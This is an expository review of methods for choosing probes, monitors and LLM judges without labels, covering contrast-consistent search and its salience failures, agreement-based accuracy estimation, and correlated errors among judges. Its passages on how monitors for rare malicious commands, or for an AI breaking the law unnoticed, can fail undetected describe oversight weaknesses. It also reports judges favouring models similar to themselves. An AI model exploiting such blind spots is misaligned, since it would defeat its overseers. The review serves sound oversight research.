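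That still leaves every feature the model represents linearly, which may include topic, sentiment and the opinion of somebody mentioned in the text. Which of these CCS finds depends largely on salience, or how much of the variation in the activations a feature accounts for. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on each half of the loss separately, using five data sets where CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind the method. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most.

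Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show the connection with a line of algebra. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*)

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the total when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. The differences within pairs therefore tend to vary a lot along a direction with a low CCS loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance directly, without reference to logic. When Burns and colleagues applied it to these differences, it was 70.1% accurate, only 1.1 points below CCS.

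In practice, CCS relies on truth being the most salient difference within each contrast pair. There is some evidence for this. Burns and colleagues found that a single pair was sometimes enough to train a good probe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports that in middle layers, unsupervised probes can generalise from easy questions to hard ones, and from contexts where a model answers truthfully to ones where it does not.

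The assumption can also fail on an ordinary data set. In COPA, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and ranks all directions by how strongly they contrast within pairs. On COPA the top direction tracked sentiment, a feature nobody had planted. Its most extreme examples contrasted outcomes such as guests going hungry and guests being gracious. The top direction was 53% accurate and the second 70%, so a developer who kept the top one would have a regret of about 0.17.

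The eigenvalues can show, without labels, when CCS may be unreliable. If one is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. A more even spread suggests that CCS could find any of several features, but does not show which of them is truth. CCS was less reliable on data sets with a more even spread. On one of these, SNLI, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over thirty random starting points. One large eigenvalue can also belong to the wrong feature. Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment by reading the examples with the most extreme outputs. A developer can identify a feature this way without labels, if a person would recognise it.

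### Experiments with planted features

Farquhar and colleagues tested the salience explanation by adding features to the prompts. In the first test, probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", then trained 50 CCS probes from different starting points on the activations of Chinchilla-70B, a language model. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes instead separated Banana from Shed perfectly, and PCA also found the random words rather than the sentiment.

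For a more realistic distraction, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence in which a character called Alice gives a random opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a clear effect. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes could simply have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

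In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids giving "company" as an answer, and showed her doing so, but never stated her view of the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA was mostly unaffected. This result is less certain than the others, because Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce it on three models and found high accuracy throughout.

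These experiments do not directly measure the regret from choosing by loss. Burns and colleagues kept the probe with the lowest loss out of ten, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50. When Farquhar and colleagues added the random words to a topic-classification task, some probes found the right topic and others found the words, so a good selection rule would have helped. But either kind of probe can have a low loss, and the probe with the lowest loss may track whichever feature is more salient.

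Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the reply that a developer could list the few features that behave like truth and pick the right one. They doubt that the list would be short, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would not rule out these sets of beliefs, since any reasonably coherent set obeys such rules.

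### Normalising within clusters

CCS can detect whether a pair ends in Banana or Shed, even though both texts in the pair end with the same word. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between the random word and the answer before it. For example, suppose that along one direction "positive" has the value +3 when Banana follows and +1 when Shed follows, while "negative" has the values −3 and −1. The averages are +2 for "positive" and −2 for "negative". Subtracting them leaves +1 and −1 for a Banana pair, and −1 and +1 for a Shed pair. Each pair now has opposite values, as CCS requires, but which answer gets +1 depends only on the random word.

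Their remedy, cluster normalisation, sorts the pairs into groups with similar activations, then subtracts the averages within each group. If Banana and Shed pairs fall into separate groups, every value in the example becomes zero and the distraction disappears. To avoid removing truth as well, the method sorts pairs by the average of their two activations. Since one text in each pair is true and the other false, truth should largely cancel out of that average. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

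They tested the method on several models. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Test | CCS, ordinary normalisation | CCS, cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| True-or-false claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Same claims, answered as a careful professor | 76% | 76% | 81% |

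Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy when there was a planted feature to remove, but it did not change the gap between the plain prompt and the professor prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity to the prompt. A developer must therefore choose a prompt as well as a probe, and the CCS loss gives no principled way to choose the prompt.

Canavan and colleagues tried the repair on a harder test, maths problems where a professor endorses one of two answers, and it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that two random words split the data into obvious groups, whereas the professor names a different number in every problem. A clustering algorithm may therefore not group the pairs by which answer the professor endorses.

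### Three harder kinds of data

Canavan and colleagues built data sets for three problems that they think the usual test sets hide: salient rival features, imbalanced classes and questions with no definite answer. They compared many methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised probes included CCS, PCA and combinations of many PCA or random probes. The prompting methods included asking the model directly and a less compute-intensive substitute for internal coherence maximisation, in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. Other probes were trained on an easier labelled task, some with the CCS loss added. They also tested probes and prompts that used the correct labels, which showed how much accuracy was achievable.

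To test salience, they gave the 8-billion-parameter model pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added one of three features at random:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one of the solutions (sycophancy) | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points of the original |
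| One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Their explanation fits Farquhar's results, but they did not measure salience independently. A developer cannot yet use the explanation to predict which features will cause problems.

They also used data in which the competing features occur naturally. One dataset, LIAR, contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's output matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When the prompt asked about correctness, every method except the combinations of PCA probes still matched leaning better. Results were similar for online comments that could be toxic, sexually explicit or both. When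 the prompt asked about explicitness, every method but one matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Changing the question therefore does not reliably change what an unsupervised probe tracks.

Imbalanced data should be a problem for CCS because of the normalisation step. If every claim in the training set is wrong, adding "True" always produces a false text and adding "False" always produces a true one. Subtracting the average for each word should then remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between the words. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the maths solutions were right, as expected, but they did as well as on balanced data, or better, when all the solutions were wrong. The normalisation argument applies equally to both cases, so it does not explain the difference.

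Canavan and colleagues scored each method on the command sequences by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on an easier labelled task scored above 0.75. That probe, which never used the imbalanced data, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data. A monitor for rare attacks would face this kind of imbalance, and a developer without labels would not know how severe it was.

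To test the methods on questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues ran the larger model on the mix of maths solutions and political claims, where only the maths should get extreme scores. They measured this by the share of the variance in the combined scores that came from within the maths scores. Two identical distributions would give 50%, and the ideal is near 100%. Every unsupervised method was below 60%, including some that scored above 0.8 AUROC on the maths. CCS partly separated the items by the data set they came from.

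Selecting by CCS loss would make this problem worse. Suppose half the pairs are maths and half are political claims. An ideal probe would have zero loss on the maths but give 0.5 to both texts in every political pair, for a loss of 0.25 per pair, so its average loss would be 0.125. A probe that was just as good at maths but confidently took sides on politics could have an average loss near zero, in which case the developer would keep the overconfident probe.

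Combining probes or adding training on easier labelled tasks helped in some cases, but no technique did well reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the language model, and they concede that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. They worry most that when a method is used for a task such as catching an AI that breaks the law unnoticed, nobody may realise the method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically. People could not necessarily detect this from the unsupervised loss, because a probe that tracks the wrong feature can also have a low loss.

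### Where labels enter unsupervised results

Even these results are better than a developer without labels could count on, because the researchers used labels to make some of the choices, most often the probe's sign. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy on the test set with both signs and reported the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues also set the sign by accuracy. For their fully unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues chose the sign with the higher AUROC.

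The sign is only one yes-or-no choice, but it has a large effect, because a probe that is 80% accurate with one sign is 20% accurate with the other. The practice also makes poor probes look better, because a probe that is 30% accurate is reported as 70% accurate.

Labels also influenced the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified maths problems. Laurito and colleagues chose theirs after preliminary experiments showed where accuracy was highest. When Burns and colleagues tested how few pairs CCS needs, they trained on the prompt that gave the highest accuracy when the model was asked directly. They also balanced their data sets so that each answer appeared equally often, which requires knowing the answers.

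This help makes positive results look stronger than they are, but it does not weaken negative ones. Canavan's probes failed even with the best sign and a layer chosen to suit CCS. The 71.2% average for CCS, by contrast, assumes somebody can set the sign correctly every time.

Burns and colleagues describe a way to set the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" into opposite groups. One of the statements must then be true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" is false, and the group it falls into is the "false" group. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the probe still works on them. A developer could repeat the test with many pairs of statements and reject the probe if the combined statements did not mostly fall into one group. That should catch a probe that tracks a random word, but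 not one that tracks the beliefs of a coherent character.

Choosing the probe's sign with a few statements whose answers are known would be simpler. If a probe is 80% accurate with the right sign, a majority vote over five random labelled statements would choose that sign 94% of the time. But the developer would then be using labels, and the five statements would have to resemble the real task.

Choosing the layer is harder. A developer could fix it in advance, like Burns and colleagues, who used the last layer by default, or choose the one with the lowest loss on fresh pairs. The UnifiedQA result gives some support for choosing by loss, but it is a single comparison, and the layer with the lowest loss may also be the one where a distracting feature is most salient. A developer could also choose the layer using a similar task that has labels, as Canavan and colleagues in effect did, but this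 assumes that the same layer is best for both tasks.

The planted-feature experiments suggest another check. A developer can add a professor's endorsement to the prompts at random, train the probe on them, and count how often its verdicts follow the endorsement. This requires no ground-truth labels because the developer knows where each endorsement went. If the verdicts follow it 95% of the time, the probe is not tracking truth, however low its loss. Passing this check would show only that the training method resists that one distraction. Canavan's probes, for example, would have looked fairly robust if tested only with punctuation and tense.

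## Agreement between candidates, and what shared errors do to it

A developer can compute an unsupervised loss for each probe separately, but measuring agreement requires at least two candidates. With three or more, agreement can provide much more information than a loss, because if the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, the developer can work out each one's accuracy from their rates of agreement alone.

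### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose several judges answer yes or no, and "yes" is correct for half of the items. Each judge makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of item. The judges also satisfy conditional independence, which means that, given the correct verdict, a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

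agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

and rearranging gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

A judge's edge over guessing is *s* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. If *c*₁₂ is the left-hand side, then *c*₁₂ = *s*₁*s*₂. With two judges, this is one equation with two unknowns. Adding a third judge gives three equations with three unknowns, which is enough to solve for all of them.

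For example, suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then *c*₁₂ = 0.48, *c*₁₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes judges 2 and 3 from the equation:

*s*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So *s*₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

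However, −0.8 also squares to 0.64. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 fit the three agreement rates equally well, because judges that are usually wrong agree with each other as often as judges that are usually right. To rule these out, the developer has to assume that most judges beat chance. The sign of a CCS probe is ambiguous in the same way, but the assumption is easier to defend for judges, because they are at least asked to answer the question.

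A developer who only wants to choose a judge doesn't need the algebra. Judge 1 agrees with judge 3 more often than judge 2 does, so judge 1 is more accurate than judge 2. In a larger pool, average agreement with the other candidates ranks any two judges correctly if the remaining judges beat chance on average. The simple criterion from the ten-answer example is sound under these assumptions.

### When two judges share errors

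Now suppose judges 2 and 3 run on the same language model and tend to make the same mistakes. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, and judge 1's mistakes are still unrelated to theirs. Judges 2 and 3 are now both wrong on 14 items in 100, compared with 6 if they were independent, which raises their agreement from 0.62 to 0.78. Judge 1's agreement with each of them stays the same.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
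|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate if all errors are independent | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate if judges 2 and 3 share errors | 0.76 | **0.96** | 0.81 |

The developer now keeps judge 2, with a regret of 0.1, and the best judge ranks last. Average agreement also favors judge 2, at 0.76, compared with 0.70 for judge 1 and 0.72 for judge 3.

A much smaller overlap would have been enough for judge 2 to overtake judge 1. This happens once judge 2 agrees with judge 3 more than 66% of the time, which only requires them to be both wrong on the same item just over 8 times in 100 instead of 6.

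Three agreement rates give no warning of this. Independent judges with accuracies of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.81 would produce exactly the same rates, so the wrong answer fits the data perfectly. A fourth judge makes a check possible. If all the errors are independent, then

*c*₁₂*c*₃₄ = *c*₁₃*c*₂₄ = *c*₁₄*c*₂₃

because each product equals *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃*s*₄. Add a fourth judge that is 75% accurate and unrelated to the others. With independent errors, all three products are 0.096. When judges 2 and 3 share errors, the last one rises to 0.224.

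The developer can now see that something is wrong, but not which pair of judges is responsible. The six agreement rates would fit equally well if judges 1 and 4 shared errors and judge 2 were 96% accurate. If only one pair shared errors, a fifth, unrelated judge would identify that pair. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) develops methods for detecting strongly dependent classifiers without labels and improving the estimates of their accuracy.

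Adding judges doesn't help if they all share the same bias. Suppose every judge mostly prefers the longer answer and departs from that rule at random, independently of the others. All the checks would pass, but the "accuracies" would measure how closely each judge follows the length rule. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can detect such an error from the scores alone.

### Estimators for larger panels

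Real panels have more than three judges, and judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other. The oldest widely used method for this situation comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). For yes-or-no questions it works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional label.
2. Use the provisional labels to estimate each judge's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items.
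3. Work out new labels, giving more weight to the judges that now appear more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Under the method's assumption of conditional independence, a judge with accuracy *a* that errs equally often on both kinds of item should get a weight proportional to log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). For accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so judges 2 and 3 together can just outvote judge 1. The mistaken estimates in the table would give judge 2 a weight of 3.13 against a total of 2.59 for the other two, so the panel would repeat judge 2's verdict on every item.

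Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that the repeated steps can also settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, particularly when they start from a poor majority vote. Their own spectral method avoids this by using the covariance between judges' verdicts. With "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1, the covariance between judges *i* and *j* is

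(2π*ᵢ* − 1)(2π*ⱼ* − 1)(1 − *b*²)

Here π is a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items, and *b* is the share of "yes" items minus the share of "no" items. Covariance is better than raw agreement for judges such as B in the ten-answer example, which marked nearly every answer as right. Two such judges agree often whether or not the answers are right, and covariance subtracts the agreement that this tendency alone would produce.

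The covariance between any two judges is the product of their values of 2π − 1 and a common factor, so the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, after a correction to its diagonal, gives those values up to scale and sign. The common factor does not affect the ranking. Parisi and colleagues also show that a vote weighted by these values can withstand a small coalition of malicious judges.

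The common factor matters when one verdict is rare. Suppose two monitors make independent errors, with accuracies of 90% and 80% on both safe and malicious command sequences, and a developer compares them on 1,000 sequences. If half the sequences are malicious, the covariance between the monitors' verdicts is 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.03. If 1% are malicious, the covariance falls to 0.019, barely larger than its standard error of 0.017. A developer choosing a monitor for rare attacks would therefore need far more unlabelled data.

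Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extend the spectral method to estimate accuracy on "yes" items and "no" items separately. They first need *b*, which they can infer from how verdicts vary together across groups of three judges. For this, the judges must be independent within every group of three as well as within every pair. They also assume that the items are a random sample and that more than half of the judges beat chance. At least three judges must have different balanced accuracies, none of them exactly 50%.

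With only two candidates, a developer cannot solve for the accuracies but can still get an upper limit on the error rates. If independent judges have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, they disagree at the rate

*e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁) = *e*₁ + *e*₂(1 − 2*e*₁)

If the two judges' errors are independent, their disagreement rate is at least *e*₁, judge 1's error rate, as long as judge 1 does no worse than chance. So if both judges beat chance, neither is wrong more often than the two disagree. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester prove a bound of this kind in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), for classifiers that each see a different part of the input. Without independence, the disagreement rate gives only a lower limit on the sum of the two error rates.

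In the three-judge example, judges 1 and 2 disagree on 26% of items, which is higher than either of their error rates (10% and 20%). But when judges 2 and 3 share errors, they disagree on only 22% of items, while judge 3 is wrong on 30%. The bound fails here because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement with logical constraints between questions. The main example is a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. No phrase can be both a city and an animal, so if a "city" classifier and an "animal" classifier both accept the same phrase, at least one of them is wrong. On four data sets, the estimated accuracies were within a few percent of the true ones.

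Constraints can sometimes show whether most classifiers are right or wrong. For example, if nothing can be both a city and an animal, and most classifiers label "sandwich" as neither, they can't be wrong about both labels, because a sandwich would then be both. Where the constraints don't settle the question, Platanios and colleagues assume that most classifiers do better than chance. Classifiers that share a mistake can still satisfy every constraint, for instance by all putting the same city in the wrong country.

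### Judges that compare models

Many judges say which of two responses is better instead of marking each response right or wrong. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* adapts the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The probability that judge *k* prefers a response from model *i* to one from model *j* is

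σ(γ*ₖ*(*qᵢ* − *qⱼ*))

where *q* is a model's quality and σ is the same function as in a CCS probe. A judge with a large γ nearly always prefers the better model, even when the gap is small. One with a γ near 0 chooses almost at random. The framework estimates every *q* and γ together from the comparisons.

For the estimates to be identifiable, at least two models must differ in quality, because otherwise γ would have no effect on the verdicts. The sampling must also give every judge a chance to compare every pair of models. Even then, adding a constant to every *q*, or doubling every *q* and halving every γ, would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the framework makes the *q* values sum to zero and the γ values multiply to one. Reversing the sign of every *q* and γ would also leave the probabilities unchanged, so the framework requires every γ to be positive. This assumes that no judge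 systematically prefers worse models, which is a stronger assumption than that most judges beat chance.

A developer could choose the judge with the highest γ. In a test with eight judges, the two that the researchers had identified beforehand as high quality got the highest values, 3.51 and 2.91, while the lowest was 0.05. But both top judges come from Moonshot AI, and shared preferences could raise both their values. According to the paper, γ measures how strongly a judge's preferences follow the estimated ranking, not whether they are correct. The method also assumes that judges' errors are independent given the quality scores, and the researchers leave shared biases to future work.

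The evidence for the framework's ranking of models is better. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations where people chose between two chatbots, the framework's ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when all judges had equal weight. The gain is useful but does not show that the judge with the highest γ agrees best with people.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

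All these methods depend on errors being independent, or nearly so, but language models have much in common, including training data and methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 42% for 349 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give about 13%. For 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

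Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. This makes little difference to a developer who relies on agreement, because conditional independence fails either way.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. This could make agreement more useful for separating strong models from weak ones, since the strong models would agree even more than their accuracy implies. But it makes choosing among strong models harder, because their agreement is then weaker evidence of which is more accurate.

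Kim and colleagues also tested using one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted mistakes they shared with the judge as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge was mistaken. A developer who selects candidates by their agreement with one trusted model would therefore tend to reject a candidate that is better than that model.

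### Measuring similarity apart from accuracy

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its stated probabilities. Expected agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. It includes the chance that both are correct and the chance that both pick the same wrong option, treating all wrong options as equally likely. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as much as expected from their accuracies, and the maximum is 1.

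For judges 2 and 3 in the example, the expected agreement is 0.62. When they share errors, their observed agreement is 0.78, so κ = 0.16 / 0.38 = 0.42. But computing the expected agreement requires the correct answers. A developer without labels sees only the 0.78, which is also what two independent judges with accuracies of 90% and 85% would produce. CAPA can therefore reveal shared errors on a labelled task, but developers can't use it to choose a judge without labels.

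Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to them. After controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

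Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so copying between models within a company does not explain the result. These findings are correlations. To show that similarity causes judges to give higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

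### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of nine AI judges contains. The judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They answered 1,000 questions on each task, and Kohli marked each answer right or wrong. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

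A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes. For *k* judges with a mean error correlation of φ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, averaging nine judges reduces random error only as much as averaging 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

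Kohli compared the panel with its best member on four tasks. SNLI is similar to MNLI, AlphaNLI asks for the more plausible of two explanations, and RewardBench asks which of two responses is better.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
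| Votes weighted by accuracy, using labels | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three tasks and level with it on the fourth. The three-judge example is similar. A majority vote is 90.2% accurate if the judges' errors are independent, slightly better than judge 1 alone, but 83.8% accurate if judges 2 and 3 share errors.

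Better aggregation recovered little of the loss. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors. A third method, which chose weights to cancel out correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

These results make choosing a single judge more attractive than combining several, but Kohli needed labels to identify the best one. The study does not report the regret from choosing by agreement. The mean correlation is not enough to calculate it, because the effect of shared errors on the ranking depends on which judges share them and how accurate those judges are. Suppose the errors of all three judges in the example had a correlation of 0.39 with one another. Judge 1 would still agree with judge 3 slightly more often than judge 2 would, 76.8% of the time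 compared with 76.3%. A thousand items would be too few to detect that difference reliably. At a correlation of 0.44, the average that Kohli found on RewardBench, the difference disappears. Less accurate judges have more errors to share, so even a uniform correlation favours them.

The reference labels for three of the tasks were the majority verdicts of 100 people, who often disagreed. If the models share a reasonable minority reading of a sentence, Kohli's method counts that reading as a shared error. This probably explains only a small part of the result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, which has definite answers, it had 1.99.

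Shared errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

### Different families and designs

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step before answering reduced it to 1.94.

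A different kind of judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On one decision model's most confident mistakes, ordinary language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors were independent. For the other model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

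Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, applied Kohli's formula to 32 judges on the three tasks with human labels and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They argue that the count depends on the target. They estimated that between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would match the panel's error in predicting the spread of human opinion.

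### Modelling the shared errors

A statistical model can try to account for a bias that judges share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as the result of true quality and hidden confounders, such as a preference for long answers, that affect several judges at once. One version, CARE-SVD, separates the associations between judges into direct links between particular judges and the effects of a few hidden factors that influence many of them. It assumes the strongest factor is quality and weights the judges by how strongly their scores respond to it.

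The other version, CARE-Tensor, suits yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups whose errors should be independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It uses the way scores vary across all three groups to infer the judges' typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder. It then uses those typical scores to estimate the probability that a response is good.

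Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges on twelve data sets. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six data sets with numerical scores. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, which is a crude way to combine numerical scores. Relative to a simple average on the same data set, the reduction was about 9%.

CARE-Tensor beat a majority vote on all six datasets with classifications or preferences. Its best result was 81.4% on summaries, where the majority vote reached 60.0% and the best rival method 71.8%. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of the six, and on one of those its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote. A developer without labels would have to decide which version to trust, although the advice to use CARE-Tensor for this kind of data would have worked here.

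CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If length influenced them more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that favor long answers most. CCS fails because of the same dependence on salience. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold, and suggest identifying the quality factor with a small set of human ratings or looking for the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The second option needs no labels, but a preference for length could affect the judges just as evenly.

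Kohli argues that methods like CARE cannot overcome the lack of independent information, but did not test it. Zhao and colleagues show that modelling a confounder can work much better than a majority vote. But their main comparisons are with other ways of combining judges, not with the best single judge, which was the harder standard in Kohli's experiments.

### Choosing a panel for diversity

Another response is to choose judges that make different mistakes. Li and colleagues examined every panel of five or seven judges from their pool of 32, on four data sets. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, this raised both accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their measure of diversity, by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate in the pool, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

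The best panel is therefore not always made up of the best judges, but the gain in accuracy is small. Li and colleagues used human labels to rank the judges, measure how their errors differed and reject less accurate panels. A developer without labels can only look for judges that disagree with the rest, and a judge that answers at random would easily pass that test.

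## Stability under repetition and retraining

Agreement compares a candidate with other candidates. Stability compares a candidate with itself, so a developer can measure it with only one. The word covers three different measurements:

- **Repetition:** the developer asks a judge the same question again and checks whether the verdict changes.
- **Retraining:** the developer trains a probe or reward model again, with another random seed or sample of data, and compares the two versions' verdicts.
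- **Settling:** the developer follows one model through training and notes when its verdicts stop changing.

### Asking the same judge again

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so a model acting as a judge can reach different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 50 times per task, on 29 tasks, which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. This flip rate was above 20% on eight tasks for each judge and reached 56% on one task. A rate above 50% is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

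A judge's flip rate limits how accurate it can be. Suppose a judge marks an answer right in 45 of 50 runs and wrong in the other 5. Whichever verdict is correct, at least 5 runs are mistaken. A judge's error rate on single runs is therefore at least its average flip rate, so a judge that flips 13.6% of the time is at most 86.4% accurate. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge that never flips could be wrong every time.

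The ceiling makes sense only where one verdict is correct. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of good responses, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so some pairs may have had no clear winner. The order of the responses also varied between runs, which may have caused some of the flips.

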